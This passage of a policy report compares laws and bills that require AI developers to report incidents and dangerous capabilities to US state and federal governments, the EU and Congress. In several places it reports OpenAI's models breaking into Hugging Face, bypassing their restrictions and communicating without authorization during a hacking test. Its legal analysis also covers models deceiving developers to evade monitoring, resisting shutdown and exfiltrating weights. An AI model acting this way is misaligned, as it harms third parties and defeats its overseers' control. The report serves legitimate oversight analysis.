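| 710 | Reports and a briefing on whether the government's process for handling security flaws is good enough at identifying AI vulnerabilities |

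Nearly all of this concerns what the government does with AI. Section 705 comes closest to the covert action law, because the agency would tell Congress before acting. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, says that his amendment on new uses would require agencies to describe the risks and advantages, the steps to reduce the risks, and plans for further testing. That list would be a good template for a notice about a dangerous capability. But the requirement would apply when an intelligence agency planned to use a model in a new way, not when the developer discovered that the model could attack a power grid.

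Two other sections would have the NSA work more closely with developers. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence and threat information with them, and section 704 would set up a facility where outside researchers could test models before release. The NSA might then be among the first to learn of a dangerous capability. As the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes them, neither section would require the NSA to tell Congress what the tests found.

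The committee also told counterintelligence officials to plan how to gather information from AI companies, including about "emerging concerns". Companies would provide the information voluntarily. The plan is limited to threats from foreign countries and entities, so it would not cover a model that misbehaved on its own.

The committee probably left AI incidents out of the bill only because of timing. The same bill would require notice when an intelligence agency refers one of its employees for prosecution, when the director materially reduces intelligence support for Ukraine, and when the State Department orders staff to leave an embassy. The committee could easily have added serious AI incidents to this list, but it published its report on August 5, only 15 days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in and two months before the Force existed.

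The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence took a similar approach in its bill. The bill would give the intelligence agencies a chief AI officer, write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and pay for wider use of the most capable models. It would also strengthen requirements for "greater information sharing on AI threats and safety". The committee's summary does not specify whether Congress would receive the information.

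Neither bill is law yet. In recent years Congress has usually passed the intelligence authorization as part of the annual defense bill, and it had not finished the 2027 defense bill as of early December 2026. Until it does, negotiators can drop or rewrite any of these provisions.

Two other parts of the Senate bill could affect the Force more than the title on AI does. Section 308 states that the Director of National Intelligence has no subpoena power and no "internal security functions". The section would confirm that Clayton cannot compel a company to report, and a company might argue that it also bars him from running any domestic reporting system.

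Section 609 would limit the definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and limit national intelligence to foreign threats. The change would help keep spy agencies out of Americans' affairs. It would also remove the committees' best arguments for a right to see reports about American AI models. Meanwhile, the administration has put the intelligence director in charge of the body that wants to collect those reports.

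## The view that a specialist agency should receive reports and pass on summaries

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents to a government agency. The agency reads the reports and decides what to pass on to legislators, who get yearly totals, an occasional full report, or nothing. Two U.S. federal proposals would set up a similar system. Supporters of this model want specialists to handle the technical details, and think legislators mainly need to know whether the law is working.

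### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is meant in part to give policymakers evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose some of what they know and gives officials some means of checking it.

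The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to METR (2026), stricter duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief, plain description, and whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company. The state attorney general can seek up to $1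 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

The largest developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. These summaries can reveal a dangerous capability before anything has gone wrong. For example, if a company was using a model internally and concluded that the model could break into well-defended computer systems, a summary might have to mention it. But the duty covers only assessments that the company carries out.

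California's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general may send the Legislature individual incident reports after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The office must also give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first yearly report is not due until January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

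The agency may forward reports to legislators, but not the summaries about internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. Legislators are therefore less likely to receive these summaries than other documents, even though the summaries are the most likely to describe a dangerous capability.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

The definition of a critical safety incident has limited the law more than the deadline has. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt.

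The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. The models had bypassed their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. The catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and cost little.

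California officials decided that the incident fell below the threshold. A company can have trouble telling whether an incident meets the threshold without a thorough investigation, yet the report is supposed to help officials decide whether one is needed. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the break-in (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

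### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office announced that a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and issue annual reports. These reports would give New York's legislators an overview, but probably not early warning of any particular incident.

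Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit could uncover an incident that the company failed to report. But Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that developers will pay their own auditors and that the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding.

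Arnold and Llerena want states to share incident reports with governors and legislatures. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use. They argue that this information is much less useful if it stays in "a state agency in Illinois".

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. It gives the European Parliament no right to see these reports. The Commission must periodically evaluate the whole act for the Parliament, but the Parliament could not rely on these reviews of the law to learn about an incident.

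A voluntary code of practice adds detail for the companies that have signed its safety chapter, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The later reports are an advantage over California's brief statement, because the cause of an incident is often unclear at first.

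The EU's definition is also uncertain. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that the act generally requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. But LawAI, a legal research institute, found in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the company had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI also had not revealed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Doubt about what the law covers may partly explain this.

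Even so, the EU has gone further than most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

### What Congress would receive under the federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the first of the federal proposals, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 2026 discussion draft would give developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. Bullock writes that some of its transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. The draft would also separate CAISI from NIST, give it $100 million a year, and turn it into something close to a regulator.

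Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and Trahan's revised version followed around the start of December. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive companies' reports. Any one of four events would set off the duty to report:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them;
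- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, under conditions much like California's.

Theft and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, which would close the largest gap in the state laws. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. As with the rule on breaches of federal computer systems, the developer could not postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

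The bill also includes a public registry. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to file a statement of its ownership and contacts to develop or operate a frontier model. Commerce would publish the list of companies that had filed, so members of Congress could see which companies had registered but not what they had reported.

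Congress would receive the following:

| What Congress would receive | Who would receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymized, combined information about critical safety incidents | Congress as a whole | Every year, starting no later than January 1, 2028 |
| A copy of any emergency order restricting a model, with the reasons and any technical assessment | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and both Judiciary committees | Within 3 days of the order |
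| Notice that an emergency order has ended or that someone has set it aside or limited it | The same four committees | Within 7 days |
| A report on the use of emergency powers | The same four committees | At least twice a year |
| A report from the Government Accountability Office on the market for independent auditors | Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce | Every year, starting within a year of enactment |

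The three-day notice is detailed and prompt, and it could include a classified annex. But Congress would receive it only if the Secretary of Commerce issued an order. If the Secretary read an alarming report and decided to do nothing, Congress would hear about the incident only as part of the annual figures. Legislators have at least as much reason to question a decision not to act as to question an order, and this arrangement would make such a decision hard to notice.

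The bill would do less to inform Congress about a capability that had caused no incident. Large developers would send Commerce summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest would also need a federally licensed independent auditor. If "emergent model capabilities" or other new information made the auditor withdraw an earlier favorable judgment, the auditor would have to tell Commerce within seven days. The auditor's report is the closest the bill comes to a notice of dangerous capability, but it would not go to Congress. Members could read the redacted audit reports, which companies would have to publish within 30 days of receiving them.

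### The case for sending reports to an agency

Few legislators could judge from a company's account whether a model escaped a test environment because it was alarmingly skilled or just because the environment was badly built. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would help, such as what prompts the models received, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents, and when it planned to restart testing. An agency can include such questions in its reporting form and investigate when the answers are vague.

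An agency can also compare cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between working out why one incident happened and analyzing many together, and notes that merely collecting reports does not reduce risk. If three companies each reported one odd failure of the same monitoring method, they might not know that others had the same problem. A specialist with all three reports could see the pattern, but a senator who received them months apart, among hundreds of other papers, probably would not.

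According to the Future of Life Institute, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice, and a government agency could warn companies and hospitals outside the group.

The recipient's power to act on a report also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order could face fines of $10 million a day. A congressional committee with the same information could not stop the model within a week.

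Bullock also argues for starting soon, because the federal government will have to respond if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, and an agency cannot acquire the necessary experts and experience in a few months. Processing incident reports would be useful practice. Federal officials could also write rules about the quality of what companies submit. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose published safety framework is brief and general but complies with California's law, leaving the state no realistic way to push the company for more.

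This is a good case for having an agency, but it depends on the agency being competent and willing. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that the legal powers would still be worth having for when attitudes change. Until then, legislators would depend on officials who might not consider an incident important. The argument is also no reason to keep legislators waiting, because an agency could analyze a report and send a short account to a committee in the same week.

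### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September paper on incident reporting, by Zaheed Kara, concentrates on improving what agencies receive and what they do with it. It notes that voluntary investigations of some of the summer's incidents produced useful lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions. The paper makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near-misses as well as incidents.
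2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose AI agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal protections that encourage companies to report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

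The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face break-in, and perhaps some of the earlier warning signs at OpenAI, under California's law. The fourth addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when it knew that an AI agent had probably attacked it but didn't know whose. The fifth is similar to a point in LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026), which notes that state laws require incident reports but don't specify what evidence a company must keep or what investigation must follow. Without such rules, a company could file its report on time and then delete the logs an investigator would need.

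Reports of near-misses could swamp a small office. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic reports, so that only the most severe require a rapid response. That seems sensible, provided the company is not the only one deciding which events are urgent.

None of the seven recommendations is about telling legislators. Better reports would give an agency more information to pass on, but would not require it to do so.

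### Annual totals come late and leave out too much

Because the FRONTIER Act's reports to Congress are annual, an incident that Commerce reviewed in January 2028 might not appear in one until January 2029. If the bill had been in force in 2026, OpenAI's break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term. Commerce might have received a report as early as the start of June, because a team at OpenAI saw the company's models communicating without authorization in late May. But unless the Secretary issued an emergency order, the bill would not have required anyone to tell Congress until the next annual report.

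Annual reports would also omit much of what legislators need. The bill would exclude anything that might compromise public safety, national security, or a company's trade secrets, cybersecurity or methods of preventing risk. Officials who applied these exceptions cautiously could remove almost everything of interest about a cyberattack by an AI agent. The reports would also be anonymous, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so enough detail to make an incident understandable might reveal which company was involved. Officials would therefore have a reason to leave that detail out.

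Totals still have some value. Greg Casar and other House Democrats could not get OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose how often their models had acted outside their limits. A reliable yearly count of reportable incidents would provide part of that information and show whether the problem was growing. Legislators could reasonably use it to decide whether to rewrite the law, but it would do little to help a committee learn why a company had kept running a test after its security system raised an alarm.

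Forwarding selected reports, as California permits, could fill this gap. But SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding whether to forward a report and does not require officials to explain why they withheld one. If the Legislature received nothing all year, its members could not tell whether no incidents had occurred or officials had judged the reports too sensitive to share.

Congress could fix much of this while keeping the agency model. The FRONTIER Act already names four committees and gives the Secretary three days to send them an emergency order. An amendment could require the Secretary to send them the most serious incident reports by the same deadline, even if the Secretary took no action. The agency would still do the technical work, and the committees would learn of these incidents early enough to ask about them.

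### What state legislators would lose

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could leave state legislators knowing less than they do now. The Great American AI Act would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower, but it would stop states from requiring developers to report incidents to any government body. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace.

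California's Office of Emergency Services would then have few or no mandatory reports to forward or count, so the annual report to the Legislature would lose most of its value. In exchange, any state's attorney general could request the reports that companies file with Commerce. This would be an improvement for states with no AI law, and attorneys general could see individual reports instead of totals. But the bill does not provide for them to share the reports with state legislators, and it directs Commerce to limit access to people with a specific need to know.

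State legislators could receive even less information if a court struck down the federal transparency and reporting duties. The LessWrong post warns that the bill's pre-emption of state laws does not depend on those duties and could survive without them. States then could not require incident reports, and their attorneys general might have no federal reports to request. The post suggests adding a sentence to the bill to make pre-emption depend on the duties. Congress could also let attorneys general brief legislative leaders in confidence, which would preserve some of the access that California's law allows today.

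## The view that legislators must be told within days

Under the FRONTIER Act or California's law, an agency could receive an alarming report and not tell legislators for months. Supporters of faster notice want to set a deadline for the agency as well as the company, or to make companies tell Congress themselves. The fullest example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026, three weeks before Hugging Face announced its break-in. The bill would require companies to report to the Secretary of Commerce, who in urgent cases would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders.

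### Which companies the bill would cover

The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself sets no fixed level of computing power or revenue. After consulting developers, outside experts and other agencies, the Secretary would designate the models and companies that meet the thresholds. These could include a company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for a new purpose) and thereby causes it to meet the thresholds.

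A capability threshold fits the bill's purpose better than a count of computing operations, since a small model might be as dangerous as a large one. But it could leave a gap if the Secretary designated models one at a time. The Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, and the developer is usually the first to know that. A company could therefore discover that its unreleased model can attack power grids and have no duty to report it, because the Secretary had not yet designated the model. Regulations that covered whole classes of models, including those still in training, would avoid this.

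### What they would report

A designated developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of seven kinds of activity has occurred:

| Reportable activity | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access | Excludes behavior that appears only because a test was designed to elicit it, if the model is not in regular use and the behavior does not indicate that it would act similarly there |
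| Theft of model weights, or a model's own attempt to move them out without permission | An attempted theft counts only if the developer thinks it had a credible prospect of success |
| An ability to aid cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure | The scale, speed or sophistication must be great enough to pose serious risks |
| An ability to speed up or automate AI research | The model must show it "when unprompted", and the developer must know or reasonably believe that the implications could be serious |
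| An ability to help people get or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The model must help people who could not otherwise do this, on a scale that could pose serious risks |
| A near-miss involving any of the above | Harm must have been reasonably likely, and only luck or some other cause unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it |
| Anything else the Secretary adds by regulation | It must relate to serious harm to national security or public safety |

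Three of the seven are dangerous capabilities, which a company would have to report even if nothing had gone wrong. This is the bill's main advance on the state laws. The wording is a little awkward because a capability doesn't "occur", but a court would probably read "occur" to mean that the developer had discovered the capability.

The near-miss category is narrower than the one in the October federal guidance. A company would not have to report a near-miss if its own safeguards stopped the model at the last moment. This has some logic, since the safeguards worked, but Hoefer points out that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. An agency might want to know that the same safeguard had been the last one left to stop a model five times in a year.

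The words "reasonably believes" may also create a loophole, because a developer that had strong evidence but avoided drawing a conclusion could argue that it never formed the belief. The tests in the FRONTIER Act and the law on federal computer breaches would be harder to evade because they depend on the evidence.

The first report could be incomplete. It would describe the incident, behavior or capability and give the date the company discovered it. It would also cover any suspected attacker, failed safeguard or other cause, and any known implications for national security or public safety. The company would have to send supplemental reports as it learned more and took steps to reduce the risk. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for first reports when there was an "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", but the bill does not specify its length.

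### What Congress would hear, and when

When a company's report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary must inform the four party leaders of Congress and six committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving the report. The House committees are Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence, and the Senate committees are Commerce, Energy and Natural Resources, and Intelligence. This list adds four chairs to the Gang of Eight and leaves out the ranking members of the two intelligence committees.

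The 48 hours begin when the report arrives, so the Secretary could not postpone the deadline by taking a long time to decide, as an agency reporting an intelligence failure can. But someone, presumably the Secretary, must still judge whether the risk is imminent or ongoing.

A separate rule for less urgent matters requires the Secretary to inform the same ten people within 30 days of receiving "any report submitted under paragraph (2)". The rule is in subsection (c), where paragraph (2) deals with supplemental reports. Read literally, it would not require anyone to tell Congress about a first report that was not urgent. Congress might never hear of that report if the company had nothing to add. If the company filed a supplement four months later, the 30 days would start then.

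This may well be a mistake, since it is hard to think of a good reason to tell Congress about supplemental reports but not original ones. The drafters may have meant paragraph (2) of subsection (b), which lists the reportable activities, and so intended to cover every report about one of them. But elsewhere subsection (c) refers to that list as "subsection (b)(2)", so a court would probably conclude that the bare "paragraph (2)" means supplemental reports. Changing "paragraph (2)" to "this section" would fix the problem.

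The press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, doesn't clear this up. It omits the 30-day rule and describes the 48-hour rule more broadly than the bill's text does. According to the release, leaders would hear within 48 hours of the most serious incidents, including evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself. The text would not require 48-hour notice of such evidence, even if it were very serious, if it presented no imminent or ongoing risk of harm.

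The gap matters because the Secretary could reasonably see no imminent risk in many dangerous capabilities, such as one that a company found in an unreleased, tightly controlled model. The company would have to tell Commerce, which is more than the state laws require, but Congress could remain as uninformed as it is now.

The bill also sets few requirements for the notice itself. The Secretary must "inform" the ten people of each report, but need not provide a copy, put anything in writing or explain what the department is doing about it, so a phone call might be enough. The bill doesn't cover dangers that the government discovers itself, either. If CAISI found a dangerous ability and told the developer, the developer would then know about it and have to file a report, but if CAISI told nobody, there would be no company report and so no duty to inform Congress.

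### Confidentiality, legal protection and penalties

The bill would exempt companies' reports from the Freedom of Information Act and state and local disclosure laws. The Secretary would have 180 days to set up procedures for protecting sensitive information. Filing a report would not waive trade secret protection or the confidentiality of a company's dealings with its lawyers.

The use restriction broadly limits how anyone may use a report against the company that filed it. Nobody could use the report as evidence against that company in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or obtain it through discovery (the process by which each side in a lawsuit gets documents from the other). The same applies to material the company created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against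 it. If Commerce shared a report with an intelligence or law enforcement agency, the restriction would still apply.

There are three exceptions. Agencies could use the information to respond to or prevent a danger, and Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty. A company would also remain liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove the case from independent evidence. For instance, a victim of a break-in could still sue the developer, but would have to prove the case without the developer's own account.

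This goes further than the Trump administration's 12 months of leniency, and it should make companies more candid. Its effect on rulemaking is less clear. Suppose reports from several companies showed that a common safety method did not work, and Commerce used them to write a rule against it. A company would object that the department was using its report to regulate it, and the department would reply that it was preventing a risk to public safety. The bill supports both arguments. Congress could still legislate, since one statute cannot stop it from passing another, so it has another reason to want the reports.

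The Secretary could demand records, issue subpoenas, order a company to produce what it had left out, and impose a fine of up to $2 million for a violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense, so a company that concealed a theft for 30 days could owe $60 million. The Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith and record when setting the amount. The bill provides no penalty if the Secretary fails to inform Congress. Congress could not easily copy the spending ban in the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, because a department that merely receives reports has no obvious operation to defund.

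### Moran's case for the bill

Moran presents the bill as compatible with rapid progress in AI. In the press release, Moran calls for AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight", and for the rule of law to apply to it. The bill would ensure that when something goes wrong with a highly capable system, the government "has the information needed to act quickly". According to PYMNTS, Moran also described the bill as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers.

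Two advocacy groups supported the bill from the start. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted leaders to learn of risks before incidents grew into larger threats. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that the government needs a "reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities, and that the bill would provide one "without dictating how companies innovate".

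Beall's point explains how a Republican wary of regulation can support a strict reporting duty. The bill would not require a license, a safety test or any particular safeguard, and a company that reported on time could carry on as before. The obvious objection is that telling legislators about a danger does not stop it. Moran seems to have partly accepted this, because a month later he co-sponsored a bill that would let the government shut models down.

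These arguments explain why the executive branch needs the information better than they explain why Congress does. An agency that can warn a power company should get the report quickly. Telling the Speaker within 48 hours needs a different justification, such as the risk that the executive branch will mishandle the report or that existing law will prove inadequate. The history of covert action supports both concerns, although Moran's public statements hardly discuss them.

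### The kill switch and evaluation bills

Moran co-sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. They would also have to tell the Department of Homeland Security about certain incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The department could order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

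The department would have to report to Congress only after issuing such an order. The report would name the company and describe the incident, the reasons for the order and the action required. Naming the company is an improvement on anonymous totals, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not assign it to a particular committee. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, when developers are most likely to discover a danger.

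The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, takes another approach. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing an advanced model, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. One stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, including trends in test results on weapons, deception and self-replication, and it would update the recommendation at least once a year. These reports could give members a much better general understanding than a series of urgent notices would, but the bill does not require the department to tell them promptly about an individual alarming result.

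| Bill | What companies must do | What Congress would receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report to Commerce within 7 days | Notice to ten leaders within 48 hours of an urgent report, and within 30 days of a supplemental one |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Report to Homeland Security within 15 days | A report on each emergency order, with no deadline |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Give the Energy Department materials for testing on request | A recommendation within 360 days of enactment, then yearly updates |
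| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Report to Commerce within 72 hours | Emergency orders within 3 days, and yearly totals of incidents |

Only Moran's bill would require anyone to tell Congress about a particular danger when the government had taken no action on it.

The bills would not fit together easily. A company covered by both of Moran's bills would have to report some events to two departments, under different definitions and deadlines. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would conflict with the shutdown power in the kill switch bill, so Congress could not simply pass those two bills as written.

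### Making companies tell Congress themselves

A stronger law would require the company to notify designated legislators directly, so that the Secretary could not delay the news. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary could decide that a risk was not imminent, describe it too mildly, or keep quiet while negotiating with the company. The Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic in June, which Senator Warner and four colleagues criticized as opaque, show that the last is a realistic concern. Direct notification would also be a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic already brief congressional staff and would mainly lose the freedom to choose when.

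Private companies already have to file some documents directly with Congress. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms register with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. Those two offices cannot punish a firm that fails to comply, so they refer it to federal prosecutors. An AI law would need a similar arrangement because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give an official it can remove the job of carrying out a law. A committee could therefore receive notices but could not fine a company for failing to send one. Prosecutors could at least act against a company that lied, because the federal law against false statements covers documents that must by law be submitted to Congress.

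The most immediate difficulty is that Congress has no secure intake system through which a company could file a sensitive report at any hour, confirm that the right members had received it and keep a record of who had read it. The offices that handle lobbying reports are a poor model because those reports are public. The intelligence committees have secure rooms and cleared staff, but these exist mainly for dealing with government agencies. Moran's bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to create a secure way to submit reports. A direct notice law would have to create one for Congress too, which would take money and staff but would not be legally difficult.

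Companies would also worry about trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect. Congress would struggle to hold its own members to such a promise. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company could not sue one who read its secrets aloud on the floor. A careful company might therefore make its notice too vague to be useful.

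The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies might argue that a reporting duty goes too far. They would have a weak case against a duty to state facts, since businesses have long had to report accidents, finances and much else. A duty to give opinions is legally riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could argue that it should not have to declare its own product a threat to national security. But the same argument would apply to a report to the Commerce Department, so it is no reason to leave Congress out. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring companies to report what the model did and when they found out, and leaving the government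 to assess the danger.

Self-incrimination is a problem for individuals more than for companies. Corporations have had no Fifth Amendment right to refuse to incriminate themselves since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), but their employees do. An engineer who had ignored an alarm might refuse to write the report explaining it. The Supreme Court has nonetheless upheld some reporting duties that carry a risk of self-incrimination, such as the law in *California v. Byers* (1971) that made drivers stop and identify themselves after an accident.

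Moran's use restriction protects "the covered model developer that submitted the report", which will normally be a company and so lack the privilege against self-incrimination. It does not clearly protect employees, who do have the privilege. Congress could extend the protection to them, but immunity can make people harder to prosecute. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because the testimony he gave Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. It would be simpler to require the report from the company and let it choose an officer who was not personally involved to submit it.

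Two documents would probably work better than one. The company could send its full report to Commerce and, at the same time, a short notice to the designated members. The notice would state the kind of reportable activity, when the company discovered it and whether the danger was continuing. It would contain no method of attack and few if any trade secrets, and the company would not have to give an opinion about national security. Members would know that a report existed, so they could ask the Secretary about it, and the Secretary could not quietly decide that it was unimportant.

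### The bill's prospects

Moran's bill had made little visible progress by July, when LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with one Republican sponsor and no cosponsors. The incident-reporting bill that had cleared committee by mid-September was evidently a different one, since Saxena notes that it also required outside audits, which Moran's does not. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the kill switch bill before the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

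Democrats will then control both houses. The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, and that it would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Democrats seemed likely to hold about 56 Senate seats, so they would need around four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Steinhauser hoped the new majority would advance both the AI Incident Reporting Act and the kill switch bill.

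President Trump could veto any such law, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Hashim's early estimate was that Democrats would have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thought Trump might sign an AI bill anyway, because the defeat could make him rethink his approach and AI companies were softening their opposition. That is plausible but far from certain, since the administration has so far preferred voluntary reporting.

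Moran's clause on telling Congress may have a better chance of passing as part of a larger bill than on its own. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, describes strong safety and transparency requirements as "table stakes". Trahan's updated version of the bill would make developers report near-misses as well as critical safety incidents, and would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies. Commerce would therefore receive much more information about dangers that had not yet caused harm. A short amendment would be enough to add Moran's 48-hour rule, with the reference to "paragraph (2)" corrected, without a new agency or a second reporting system.

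## What has to be reported

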